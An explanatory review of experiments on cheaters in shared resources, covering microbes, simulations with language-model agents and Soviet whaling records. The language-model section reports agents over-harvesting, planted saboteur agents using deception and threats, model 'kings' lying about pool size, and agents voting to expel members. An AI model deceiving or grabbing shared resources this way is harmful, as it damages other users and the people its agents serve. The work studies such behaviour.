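Experiments with people usually end after an hour or two, and researchers can only estimate beforehand how many players will take too much. Microbes allow a cleaner test because researchers can mix two strains of one species in any proportion and follow them for dozens of generations within a week. One strain, the producers, uses some of its own resources to make a shared product, while the other, the cheaters, lacks a gene for making it. If each strain has its own fluorescent colour or antibiotic resistance, researchers can count both at any time.

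### A commons that its users make

In most microbial experiments, the shared resource exists only because some of the cells make it, unlike the fish in a lake, which breed whether or not the fishing boats hold back. A typical resource is an enzyme that cells release to break large food molecules into pieces any cell can absorb. A cheater does harm because it adds nothing to the supply, though it may eat no more than its neighbours. A depleted lake usually recovers if people leave it alone, but a culture that has lost its producers cannot. A culture with too few cells can also starve because the cells don't make enough of the resource for one another, whereas a lake does better with fewer boats.

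These experiments are therefore closer to the public goods game that the Zurich students played than to Hardin's pasture. *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat* describes an experiment more like a fishery, in which two types of yeast competed for glucose. The type that used glucose quickly but wastefully completely displaced the type that used it slowly but efficiently. Because the wasteful type could survive without the efficient one, the culture became less productive but did not die out.

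### Bacteria that starve together

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* runs out of food, thousands of cells gather into a mound. Some turn into hardy spores, while more than 90% die, according to *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity* (Jahan, Larsen and colleagues, 2022). Certain mutants form few or no spores on their own, but form more than their share of the spores when mixed with normal cells.

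Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive Fates of Bacterial Social Parasites*, mixed several such cheater strains with normal cells and put the mixtures through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth. The outcome depended on the cheater strain. Some persisted in large numbers with little effect on the total population, and others persisted after causing a severe crash. Some died out, leaving only normal cells. In other mixtures, the whole population went extinct.

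Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, followed one kind of cheater, which lacks a signal that cells need to build mounds, through a single round of starvation. The ratio of cheaters to normal cells rose about fourfold among the spores, and the last column of the table follows from this result.

| Cheaters at the start | Mounds | Cheaters among the spores |
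|---|---|---|
| 20% | normal | about 50% |
| 33% | normal | about 67% |
| 50% | normal | about 80% |
| 67% | a few | very few spores of either kind |
| 80% | none | no mounds to form spores in |

If the spores regrew in the same proportions, a population with 20% cheaters would have 50% in the second round and 80% in the third, when it could no longer build mounds. A population that started with 1% cheaters would reach about 72% after four rounds if the fourfold advantage also held when cheaters were rare. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because earlier studies cited by Hoang and colleagues found anything from no advantage to about a 380-fold advantage for the same kind of mutant in equal mixtures.

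Normal cells can also evolve a defence. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes a laboratory experiment in which a strain that cheaters of this kind kept exploiting evolved to suppress them, probably with a toxin. The strain resembles the enforcers in Sethi and Somanathan's model, except that its ability to punish evolved during the experiment.

### Yeast in sugar water

Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by making an enzyme that splits the sucrose into simpler sugars. A producer keeps only about 1% of the sugar it releases, and the rest drifts away to other cells. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, mixed producers with cheaters that lack the gene for the enzyme. Every day they moved a sample into fresh sucrose, diluting the culture 667-fold, so the cells had to double nine or ten times a day to maintain their numbers.

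Researchers started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of producers and followed them for five days. On a plot of density against the share of producers, a line divides the cultures into two regions. Those on the dense side spiralled towards a lasting state in which 8.6% of the cells were producers. Those on the sparse side died out, even though their share of producers was rising.

Both patterns come from the 1% of the sugar that producers keep. In a dense culture, simple sugars are plentiful and cheaters grow faster because they do not make the enzyme. As producers become rarer, the sugar runs short, and producers then grow faster because they have their own 1%. The copying models have the same kind of feedback between behaviour and resource. In a sparse culture, producers also outgrow cheaters, but both grow too slowly to replace the cells lost to dilution. Because survival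 depends on the number of producers in each drop, a culture with a smaller share of them needs more cells in total to survive.

A dense culture of producers is well inside the safe region, so a few cheaters that arise in it will spread without destroying it. They end up as more than 90% of the cells, and the culture shrinks by only about 3%. But it becomes much more fragile, as Sanchez and Gore found when they made conditions harsher.

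| Test | Producers only | Mixture with cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting density (cells per microlitre) | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Survived one day of 32,000-fold dilution | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Survived a sudden, lasting rise in dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Survived the same rise in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The one-day shock left about 1.9 producers per microlitre in the pure cultures but only 0.16 in the mixed ones, too few to supply the rest of the cells. From ten shocks of different strengths, Sanchez and Gore estimated that the mixed cultures were about five times less resilient. Someone monitoring only the number of cells would have noticed almost nothing wrong before the shock. Sanchez and Gore tested only dilution, but they expect a temporary change in temperature or sugar to have a similar effect.

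### Why cheaters doom a well-mixed culture

In the chemostat model, producers keep none of the benefit for themselves. The outflow from the stirred vessel removes cells at a rate D. If F is the growth rate that the digested food allows, cheaters grow at a net rate of F − D. Producers put a fraction q of what they eat into growth and the rest into the enzyme, so their net rate is qF − D.

When producers live alone at a steady density, qF equals D, so a few added cheaters grow at D(1 − q)/q, which is always positive. With q at 0.8, as in the model's worked example, their number grows by about 28% each time the flow replaces the vessel's contents. Starting from one per million producers, the cheaters would match the producers in number after about 55 replacements. Later, too few producers remain to digest the food, F falls below D, and the flow washes out both strains.

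The theorem holds for any starting share of cheaters above zero, even if the inflow varies. The critical share is therefore zero, as it was in Hauser and colleagues' game when conserving players took their full fair share. But the equations treat cells as a continuous quantity, and in a real vessel a single cheater might wash out by chance before it multiplied.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, tried this with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that needs a shared enzyme to digest protein. Producers alone held a steady density in two eight-day runs. Of four cultures that started with 10% cheaters, which use the enzyme without making it, three fell below the instrument's detection limit. The fourth survived at about a sixth of the density of producers alone, perhaps because a faster-growing producer had evolved.

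The cheaters in the collapsing cultures levelled off at around 80%. This species makes the enzyme only when its cells are dense enough to sense one another, so once producers became sparse they stopped spending resources on it, and both strains declined together. Mutants that made no enzyme also appeared in the two cultures that began with only producers, and made up 3% and 5% of the cells by the end. If the theorem describes these cultures well, they too would eventually have collapsed.

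Microbiologists have rarely observed such collapses, partly because they usually grow cells in closed flasks, where cheaters can stop a culture's growth but nothing removes the existing cells. A chemostat removes cells continuously, much as deaths do in a natural population.

### Evolutionary suicide

Evolutionary suicide occurs when natural selection makes a viable population unable to persist. Parvinen reviews the theory in *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) and presents it as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinction, that a species fails to adapt to a changing environment.

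According to Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, a population can evolve to extinction only if it vanishes abruptly as the trait becomes more extreme. If it shrank smoothly to nothing instead, there would be so few individuals left near the point of extinction that each would live almost as if it were alone. A slightly less extreme type, which can survive in those conditions, would then outgrow a more extreme type, which cannot, and selection would pull the population back. If the population is still large just before it vanishes, the others can support the more extreme type, which keeps spreading past the point where the population can survive.

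The lake with fixed catches has this kind of abrupt threshold, because the stock is still 500 tonnes at the largest catch it can sustain. A chemostat of producers also has one, since it is bistable and the cells wash out if it starts with too little enzyme.

Evolutionary suicide can happen without a distinct group of cheaters. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes soil microbes that each use some fraction of their food to make a shared enzyme. In a large, isolated population, a mutant that uses a slightly smaller fraction always grows faster. Enzyme production therefore declines step by step, with only small differences between neighbours at any stage, until the population can no longer survive.

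In these examples, shirking is advantageous because others still contribute. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, argue that a population can drive itself extinct even when an individual's advantage does not depend on what others do. The yeast does not fit the definition, because its cheaters spread but the culture survives until something else goes wrong.

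### Clumps, surfaces and small groups

Stirring gives every cell equal access to the shared product. In soil, a cell's neighbours are mostly its close relatives, so cheaters mostly meet other cheaters. Under the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, helping at a loss to oneself can spread if the recipient's gain, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the helper's loss. Jahan and colleagues report relatedness of 0.86 to 0.97, where 1 means genetically identical, in wild groups of a slime mould that also gathers when starved. At 0.9, helping can spread if the recipient gains more than about 1.1 times what the helper loses. Relatedness is also very high in wild groups of *Myxococcus*, so laboratory mixtures with many cheaters probably overstate the danger to this bacterium in nature.

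In the laboratory, clumping can similarly keep a non-cooperating minority from spreading. In *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (2026), researchers mixed yeast cells that stick together with cells that do not, at a ratio of about 100 to 1. The non-sticking cells stayed at around 1% under normal conditions, and their share fell when the researchers added acetic acid, which harms the cells.

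Small groups can help cooperators if some of the groups contain no cheaters. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* (2025) uses engineered bacteria that burst when exposed to an antibiotic, releasing an enzyme that destroys the antibiotic. Their sacrifice can benefit their own strain if the population is split into groups that start from one or two cells, because the survivors in a group are then likely to be the same strain.

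Kalathera, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Bottleneck size drives the evolution of cooperative traits*, tested less extreme splitting in *Myxococcus*. They took populations through ten cycles of growth, starvation and hunting other bacteria, carrying over either 1% or 15% of the cells each time. With 1%, all the strains they tested still made about as many spores as their ancestor. With 15%, good and poor spore-makers coexisted, and most of the strains made more spores when mixed with the ancestor while reducing the ancestor's output. But even the 1% sample contained about 100,000 cells, and in the researchers' simulation the fitness penalty for cooperating affected the outcome while sample size did not. It therefore remains unclear why the two sets of populations diverged.

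Producers can be protected even in a chemostat if they form a biofilm, a layer of cells on the vessel's wall that keeps part of the enzyme close to the cells that make it. Lynn, De Leenheer and Dalziel (2025), in *Cooperative environmental engineering via biofilm formation can stabilize consumer-resource systems*, added a biofilm to the model. They simulated many settings under which producers could survive alone, then added cheaters. Both types persisted in 74.2% of the runs, and producers drove out the cheaters in 13.1%. The whole population collapsed in 56 runs, about one in 1,800, typically because the biofilm was too small. The remaining runs included some in which the biofilm stayed stable while the flow washed the cells out of the surrounding liquid.

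These results depend on the assumption that cheaters never live in the biofilm. The model therefore shows what a refuge can do if it keeps cheaters out, much like the defended territories in Zandee and colleagues' simulation. It does not test how well a real biofilm keeps them out.

The population crash that cheaters cause can rescue cooperation when space limits which cells share with each other. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) found this in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, which combined theory with experiments on engineered bacteria that need a shared product to survive a lethal stress. A likely reason is that a crash leaves small, scattered groups, and the groups that happen to be mostly producers are the ones that grow back.

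## Simulations with learning agents and language models

Unlike microbes, software agents can talk, plan, read rules and make promises. They can also play as many rounds as the budget allows, whereas repeating the same dilemma hundreds of times with people is expensive. Researchers can add a heavy user to the group and script its behavior.

Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a commons with reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Large language models can play without such training because they can read a description of a game and reply with a decision. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, used them to build GovSim, a simulation that several later studies have adapted. In its fishery, five agents share a lake.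 Each month every agent decides how many fish to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100. All but the strongest models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best lasted the full period in fewer than 54% of runs. Groups did much worse when their agents could not talk.

### A lake that doubles

In GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double. Starting with a full lake, the agents can catch 50 fish a month indefinitely, or 10 each. Suppose four agents take 10 and the fifth takes 20. They catch 60 fish in the first month, and the remaining 40 double to 80. They catch 60 again in the second month, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 fish, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake.

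If the total catch is H, the stock holds steady only at 2H, and any gap below that level doubles every month. With a catch of 60, the steady level would be 120, more than the lake can hold, so the stock is 20 short at first, then 40, then 80. If the fifth agent took 11 fish instead of 20, just one too many, the stock would run 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38, and the agents would empty the lake in the sixth month. In the earlier lake with fixed catches, a fleet that took one tonne too many took about 140 years to do the same. GovSim has no plateau like that lake's, because every missing fish means one fewer young fish.

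The other four agents could save the lake, but only if they react quickly. If they react in the first month, they have to cut their catch to 7.5 fish each, and if they wait until the second, to 5. By the third month, the heavy user's 20 fish are all that the lake can replace, so the others would have to stop fishing. Collapses within a few rounds are therefore partly a product of GovSim's growth rule and are weak evidence of how fast a real fishery would fail.

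### One scripted heavy user

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, ran GovSim with four agents for up to 12 rounds and made one of them uncooperative. They tried six behaviours: greedy taking, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing early to set the terms, and panic buying. A separate language model wrote several round-by-round plans for the uncooperative agent, scored them, picked the best and revised it during the game. The table shows averages over the six behaviours.

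| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, nobody planted | Runs that lasted 12 rounds, one planted | Average rounds, nobody planted | Average rounds, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

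Kulshreshtha and colleagues summarise their result as perfect stability without the planted agent and rapid collapse with it, but this describes only the two GPT models. Groups of the other four models often ruined the resource by themselves, and Mistral 7B groups did so in the first round with or without the planted agent.

The GPT groups also show how much one agent can take before it does lasting harm. Without a planted agent, each of the four members collected 10 units a round, for a total of 120 over 12 rounds. The lake can replace 50 a round, so one member could have taken 20 a round indefinitely while the other three took 10 each. The greedy plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print calls for 25. If the other three stuck to 10, the stock would start the first four rounds at 100, 90, 70 and 30, and run out during the fourth. The greedy agent would end up with at most 100 fish, fewer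 than the 120 it could have had by fishing like the others.

Greedy taking and early grabbing destroyed the resource fastest, while groups with a deceiver or a punisher lasted longest. The punisher takes 8 or less until another agent takes more than 8, and from then on it takes 40 every round. In the printed example another agent takes 15, which would be harmless if the other three took 8 each, because the total would be 39. The punisher's 40 is by itself four fifths of what the lake can replace. This is an odd form of enforcement because it damages the lake, whereas Sethi and Somanathan's enforcers damage the offender's gear.

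### Bots in an orchard

Other studies use a game called Commons Harvest, in which agents walk around an orchard and eat apples. How quickly a tree regrows apples depends on how many it still has, and a tree that loses its last apple disappears for good. Each tree is therefore a separate small stock, and one careless agent can destroy a tree that all the others have spared.

In *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues put two bots that harvest without restraint into the orchard for a short, medium or long period, then removed them. Some groups consisted of reinforcement-learning agents and others of agents run by the language model GPT-4. The researchers scored each group's resilience by comparing its apples, surviving trees, equality and hunger with the same group's results when no bots came. Both kinds of group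 scored lower the longer the bots stayed, but the GPT-4 groups scored higher than the reinforcement-learning groups for all three periods. The GPT-4 agents seemed to change their harvesting after the bots left, whereas the reinforcement-learning agents went on eating at the same pace.

That ranking is weaker than it looks because the study measured each group against its own undisturbed behaviour, so a group that strips its trees anyway has less to lose when bots arrive. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) instead used one shared baseline to compare GPT-4 agents with people. A single over-harvesting bot stayed for the whole game, and the researchers also removed apples at random one to three times.

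Human groups kept the orchard going, while groups of GPT-4 agents had usually eaten everything within 250 steps. Exchanging messages helped the agents a good deal, but they still did worse than the human groups, which did nearly as well without talking as with it. In a harder game, four times as long and with slower regrowth, people still kept about 60% of the trees, mostly by leaving at least one apple on each. When the human players could talk, the apples were shared slightly less equally, and the researchers suggest that the players may have been keeping the bot away from the trees. If so, they were using the same remedy that worked in models with borders.

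The experiment does not isolate the damage done by the bot, because every disturbed game also included the random removals. Some of GPT-4's failures may also come from the translation of its surroundings into a written description, whereas people could see the orchard.

### One agent who may take the rest

In these studies the heavy user has the same rights as everybody else, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gives one of four agents more rights, following a laboratory experiment with people by Cox, Ostrom and Walker. The pool holds up to $120, and whatever remains after a round doubles. Three "peasants" may take up to $30 each. A "king" then sees what they took and may take any or all of the rest. In a milder version, a "boss" also moves last but may take no more than $30. In a harsher one, the king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. The prompts did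 not encourage greed or cooperation.

Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left in the pool. If all four take $15, then $60 remains and each earns $5 + $15 = $20, or $240 over the 12 rounds. A king who seizes the $75 that the peasants leave earns $25 once and nothing afterwards. Even a completely selfish king therefore gains from seizing everything only in the last round.

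The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, with five runs per entry.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the eleven models Borah tested, the survival rate was 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. In the runs where GPT-4o and o3 sustained the pool, the king took little until the final round, as a self-interested king would. GPT-4o-mini kings took about 96% of the pool in round one, which ended the game. Among the six models in the table, kings who could misstate the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it, which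 gives peasants a reason to take less.

Peasants could sometimes empty the pool without the king's help. Borah reports that human peasants left $13.41 and human kings took $18.16. These figures are consistent only if each peasant left $13.41 of the $30 allowance, so the kings took about a quarter of the remaining $70. On the same reading, o4-mini peasants took $27 each in the first round. Three of them would take $81, the remaining $39 would grow to $78, and the peasants could empty the pool in round two even if the king never took anything.

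### Groups of hundreds, and a threshold of one third

GovSim and Borah's games have four or five players. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reached groups of 256 by asking a language model only once for each agent. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program, which played 20 rounds without communication. Half of the requests were for a strategy with a "collective" attitude and half for a "selfish" one.

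In their common-pool game, a conserving user in a group of n takes 1/(2n) of the stock each round, and a heavy user takes twice as much. If a share m of the group always extracts heavily and the rest always conserve, the fraction of the stock left after a round is

(1 − m)/2

What is left, R, then grows to R + 2R(1 − R/K), where K is the most the resource can hold. A small remnant almost triples, so a sparse stock changes each round by a factor of

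3(1 − m)/2

When m is above one third, this factor is below 1 and the stock shrinks towards zero. At exactly one third, the stock also shrinks, but very slowly. For m below one third, the stock level is found by solving for the point where growth replaces the catch.

| Share of always-heavy users | Lasting stock, as a share of capacity | Total catch per round, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
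| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 86% | 48% |
| 20% | 63% | 38% |
| 30% | 20% | 13% |
| 33.3% or more | 0% | 0% |

The earlier formula for catches that rise and fall with the stock gives the same answer. A group of only conserving users would remove half of the stock, a group of only heavy users would remove all of it, and the break-even fraction is two thirds, so the critical share is (2/3 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/2), or one third. A group of four can sustain the stock with at most one always-heavy user, a group of 16 with five, a group of 64 with 21, and a group of 256 with 85. The threshold applies to the long run, so with 40% heavy users, about 4% of the stock remains when a 20-round game ends.

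Many of the selfish strategies that the models wrote looked at the remaining stock before deciding, and those from Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to start aggressively and ease off as the stock ran low. Across all the histories that Willis and colleagues tested, selfish strategies conserved in 12% to 28% of cases, depending on the model, and collective strategies in only 33% to 67%. A group with one third selfish strategies therefore differs from a group with one third always-heavy users.

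Welfare, the total catch compared with the best and worst possible, fell in every game as the selfish share grew. In groups of four, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite managed the common pool well whatever the mix of selfish and collective strategies. In groups of 64, its strategies reached only half the possible welfare even when all were collective. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini kept welfare high in all-collective groups of any size, but did worse in larger groups once selfish strategies were the majority.

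Willis and colleagues then let 512 simulated users copy one another's choice of model and attitude. Each user compares payoffs with another user chosen at random and is more likely to switch if the other earned more. Payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, and a user switches half the time when both earned the same and only 73% of the time when the other's lead is as large as possible. After 2,000 generations, 56% of users in groups of four were collective, and welfare was 91% of the maximum possible. In groups of 64, the figures were 19% and 15%.

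They attribute the difference to competition between groups, and the one-third threshold shows how that could work. Suppose half of a large population always extracts heavily and groups form at random. About 31% of groups of four contain at most one heavy user, so their stock lasts, and the conserving users in those groups do well enough for others to copy them. Fewer than 1% of groups of 64 stay below the threshold, so almost nobody sees conserving users do well. Large groups are safer when heavy users are rare. If 20% of the population always extracts heavily, 18% of groups of four exceed the threshold, compared with fewer than 1% of groups of 64.

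### Depletion without a deviant

In each of these experiments, particular agents are to blame. *Draining the Energy Commons* instead had four copies of the same model share an electricity reserve for 24 rounds. Each agent had to cover its own demand at night and could draw on the reserve, contribute to it, or switch off some flexible demand. The prompt included an instruction to keep their own supply going and a warning that heavy draws could reduce what the group would have later, but no instruction to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate.

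The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refilled. Together the agents needed 11 kWh a round from it. When the reserve could replace 11 or 13.75 kWh a round, all three model families kept it very near, at or above its most productive level. When it could replace at most 10 kWh, every family drew it down. At 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied it, on average between rounds 14 and 20.

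The group could have avoided this. At 9.17 kWh it needed to save less than 2 kWh a round, or about 0.46 kWh per agent out of a nightly demand of 10 kWh. Calculated benchmarks also show that players who cared only about their own service would have kept the reserve if they valued the next round at 95% of the present one, but would have emptied it at 90%. The real groups' results were close to those of the less patient players. The study does not conclude that the models discount the future, since poor planning or a failure to coordinate could produce the same result.

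This matters for baselines in the planted-agent experiments. If four identical agents each ask for slightly too much, the stock can decline just as it would with three careful agents and one greedy one, so the stock alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Agents that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studies a group of five GovSim agents that could make their own rules. Agents could propose laws as short computer programs, a checker tested each one, and a majority vote put it into force. A law could set catch limits, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel a member. Every agent needed seven fish a round and dropped out for good if it ran out of fish and savings.

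When the lake could replace 50 fish a round and the group needed 35, law-making raised the share of runs in which nobody starved over all 12 rounds from 52.5% to 75%. This gain is uncertain because it loses statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank, law-making hardly helped. In the harshest version, the lake could eventually replace only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five, and 2.5% of groups with law-making avoided starvation, compared with none of the groups without it.

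In that last game, five agents are too many for the lake even if each takes only the bare minimum, so expelling one reduces consumption without punishing any offence. Laws whose preview named the agent to be removed made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. In the harshest game, 91 of the 118 such laws proposed would have removed two or more agents at once, although a full lake could have fed four.

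A starting treasury of 100 units raised the success rate in the harshest game from 2.5% to 27.5%, because agents voted to share it out and rarely proposed expulsions. Letting the models reason longer had an equally large effect, but all the successful groups had reduced their membership. Letting one agent enact laws on its own raised the rate to 15%, a gain that could be due to chance.

Rehm also replayed one law to many voters, varying only when the removal would happen. If the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, 8% approved. If the removal would come later, under a condition nobody had yet met, 55% approved, and most voters mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. Agents may find it easier to agree in advance that a future offender must go than to expel someone they can identify. Rehm did not test this on heavy users. Binding votes among people protected every pool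 in Hauser and colleagues' main test, but those votes could not remove anyone from the group.

### Telling the model from the prompt and the game

A collapse in one of these simulations could come from the model, the wording of its prompt or the rules of the game. Researchers can separate these causes by changing one at a time and holding the others fixed.

Borah reran the game with neutral names, "Agent D" for the king and "Agent A" for a peasant, in case the word "king" led the language models to act out a story. GPT-4o-mini still took 98% of the remaining pool and ended the game in about one round, and GPT-4o still kept the pool going for all 12 rounds. Borah checked only these two models, but they are the two extremes in the study.

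Wording strongly affected the votes in Rehm's experiments. In the harshest setting, 91% of agents voted for their own removal when the ballot included an added sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% when the sentence was about self-interest. The behavior of Kulshreshtha and colleagues' planted agents also depends largely on their prompts. The greedy one is instructed to deplete the area as quickly as possible. Groups kept about 51% of their baseline score for overall health with a single generated plan and no further selection, and 16% with the full pipeline of choosing and revising plans. These runs measure how much damage a determined saboteur can do, but not how often a model would become one.

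GovSim has an optional message that gives agents the largest amount each of them could take without the resource shrinking next month, as Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. The prompt then supplies the sustainable catch, which an agent would otherwise have to work out itself.

The energy experiment best isolates the effect of the game's rules, since the same models with the same prompt preserved a fast-refilling reserve and emptied a slow one. Models also differ greatly under identical rules and prompts. Equal agents running GPT-4o, GPT-5 or GPT-4o-mini all sustained Borah's pool, but adding a king's powers made their results diverge completely.

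Lack of understanding explains only part of this. GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable catch in all 50 of Borah's test questions, and all six models Borah questioned preferred the sustainable strategy to taking the maximum immediately, at least 92% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini kings took nearly everything in the game. Greater reasoning effort does not reliably help either. In the energy experiment, it cut Gemini's shortfall by more than three quarters but made no clear difference for GPT or Grok.

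### What this says about agents in use

Willis and colleagues have in mind many assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with a limit on requests. They also point to web crawlers that overloaded small sites. These cases are only loosely comparable to a fishery. A service that slows down under heavy traffic recovers as soon as the traffic drops, so it has no stock to use up, and a shared budget does not grow back at all. Thresholds such as one third apply to resources that regrow from what is left, and the energy reserve is the closest example here.

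Software also makes some remedies easy to apply. In a four-agent GovSim lake, a program that refused any catch above 12 would make collapse impossible if the lake started full, because the agents could never take more than 48 in total. Similarly, in Borah's comparison of the capped boss with the uncapped king, the cap decided for several models whether the pool survived. An operator who controls the resource can usually impose such a limit. Assistants from many companies that share a resource no single operator controls are much more like the fishing boats.

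The larger worry may be that many agents run on the same model. Most of the simulations use copies of one model for every agent, which is artificial, but many real assistants also run on a few models. If one of those models tends to ask for slightly too much, the heavy users are no longer a minority of unusual individuals. An update to that model could change the behavior of everyone who uses it, so the share of heavy users could shift overnight. None of these studies measures such a shift, and Willis and colleagues' simulation would miss it because its users switch models one at a time.

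The best-supported conclusion is that language-model agents can ruin a shared resource without being instructed to, and that testing them one at a time would not reveal it. How often they would do so in real use is much less clear, because many of the models were small or already old when the researchers ran them, the games last a few dozen decisions, and the agents have no reputation to lose. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links behaviour in cooperation games, including a common pool shared by ten players, to how well teams of models do on scientific tasks. Those teams work towards a common goal, however, whereas the assistants in Willis and colleagues' example serve different people and have no stake in one another's results.

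## Records of fisheries, whaling and other real commons

Researchers cannot randomly assign whaling fleets to obey or break the rules, so they study real commons by reconstructing who took how much, often from records that the heavy users hid or falsified. In the best-documented cases, the heavy users took from about a fifth to more than half of the total.

### Soviet whaling

The International Whaling Commission, which grew out of a 1946 treaty, set catch limits, seasons and minimum sizes, and banned the hunting of some species. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and from 1948 secretly ignored it for about thirty years. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham used formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers to estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them to the commission. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks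 and reported 2,710, or about one in eighteen.

In the Antarctic season of 1961–62, the Soviet Union ran four of the 21 whaling fleets, or 19%. Its reported catch was 18.5% of the official total, but it actually took 28% of the whales killed. If the other nations reported honestly, the average Soviet fleet killed about 1.65 times as many whales as the average foreign fleet, and the true total was about 13% above the official one.

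The crews took whatever met their production targets fastest, which in the late 1950s was usually humpbacks. Whale populations might have withstood the excess if the crews had spread it over all species and many years. Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues sorted the post-war kills by region in *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union*.

| Waters south of | Soviet catch | Other nations' catch | Soviet share |
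|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 8,779 | 18,180 | 33% |
| Eastern Australia and New Zealand | 22,569 | 15,577 | 59% |
| The Pacific islands farther east | 7,195 | none listed | 100% |

Overall, one nation took about 53% of these humpbacks. The paper's total of 72,542 whales counts 242 Soviet kills twice, and the table corrects this. Soviet fleets also killed 7,177 humpbacks that Clapham and colleagues could not assign to a region.

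More than half of the Soviet humpback catch came in two seasons, 1959–60 and 1960–61. About 20,400 of those whales came from the waters south of eastern Australia and New Zealand. Biologists estimate that the eastern Australian population, which lives in roughly the same region, numbered 26,000 to 31,000 before whaling.

The shore stations had little warning before their catches collapsed. Tangalooma, in Queensland, almost exactly filled its quota every year from 1952 to 1960, then caught 591 of a permitted 660 whales in 1961 and 68 of 600 in 1962. New Zealand's catch fell from 361 in 1960 to 80 in 1961 and 32 in 1962. The station on Norfolk Island caught its full quota of 170 in 1961 and only four whales in 1962. Clark and Mangel's simulated tuna crews also kept making good catches until the fishery was almost gone.

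Clapham and colleagues cite estimates that by 2008 the eastern Australian humpback population had recovered to 27–31% of its original size and the population around the Pacific islands to 20–25%. Recovery has been faster in the west, where *New insights into prime Southern Ocean forage grounds* describes the humpbacks as thriving.

### Would the lawful whalers have ruined the stock anyway?

The other nations were not clearly conserving the whales either. Their whalers took an average of about 1,100 humpbacks a year from the eastern waters between 1949 and 1962. If the population there could hold 29,000 whales and grow by 10% a year when small, a generous rate for an animal that bears one calf at a time, its maximum sustainable yield under the logistic formula would be about 725 whales a year. Lawful whaling at 1,100 a year would then have emptied even a full stock in roughly fifty years.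 The Soviet fleets killed as many whales in two seasons as the lawful whalers would have killed in eighteen years at their average rate.

On these assumptions, the Soviet catch hastened a collapse that the commission's own limits were already causing. Ivashchenko and Clapham also blame the commission for keeping limits too high while evidence of decline mounted. The Soviet authorities defended their catch by telling scientists and whalers who asked that the country had taken less than 15% of the whales killed in modern Antarctic whaling. Ivashchenko and Clapham call this figure misleading, because the Soviet fleet made many of those kills within a few years, in populations that other nations had already reduced.

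The false reports also made the commission's rules worse. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to take the smaller females, the sex that whaling had already depleted.

Some nations thought to be honest also cheated. *What's the catch?* casts doubt on Japanese records of sperm whales from the North Pacific, and *Stretching the truth* describes how Japanese whalers there recorded undersized whales as longer than they were. This makes it hard to say what share of users were not conserving.

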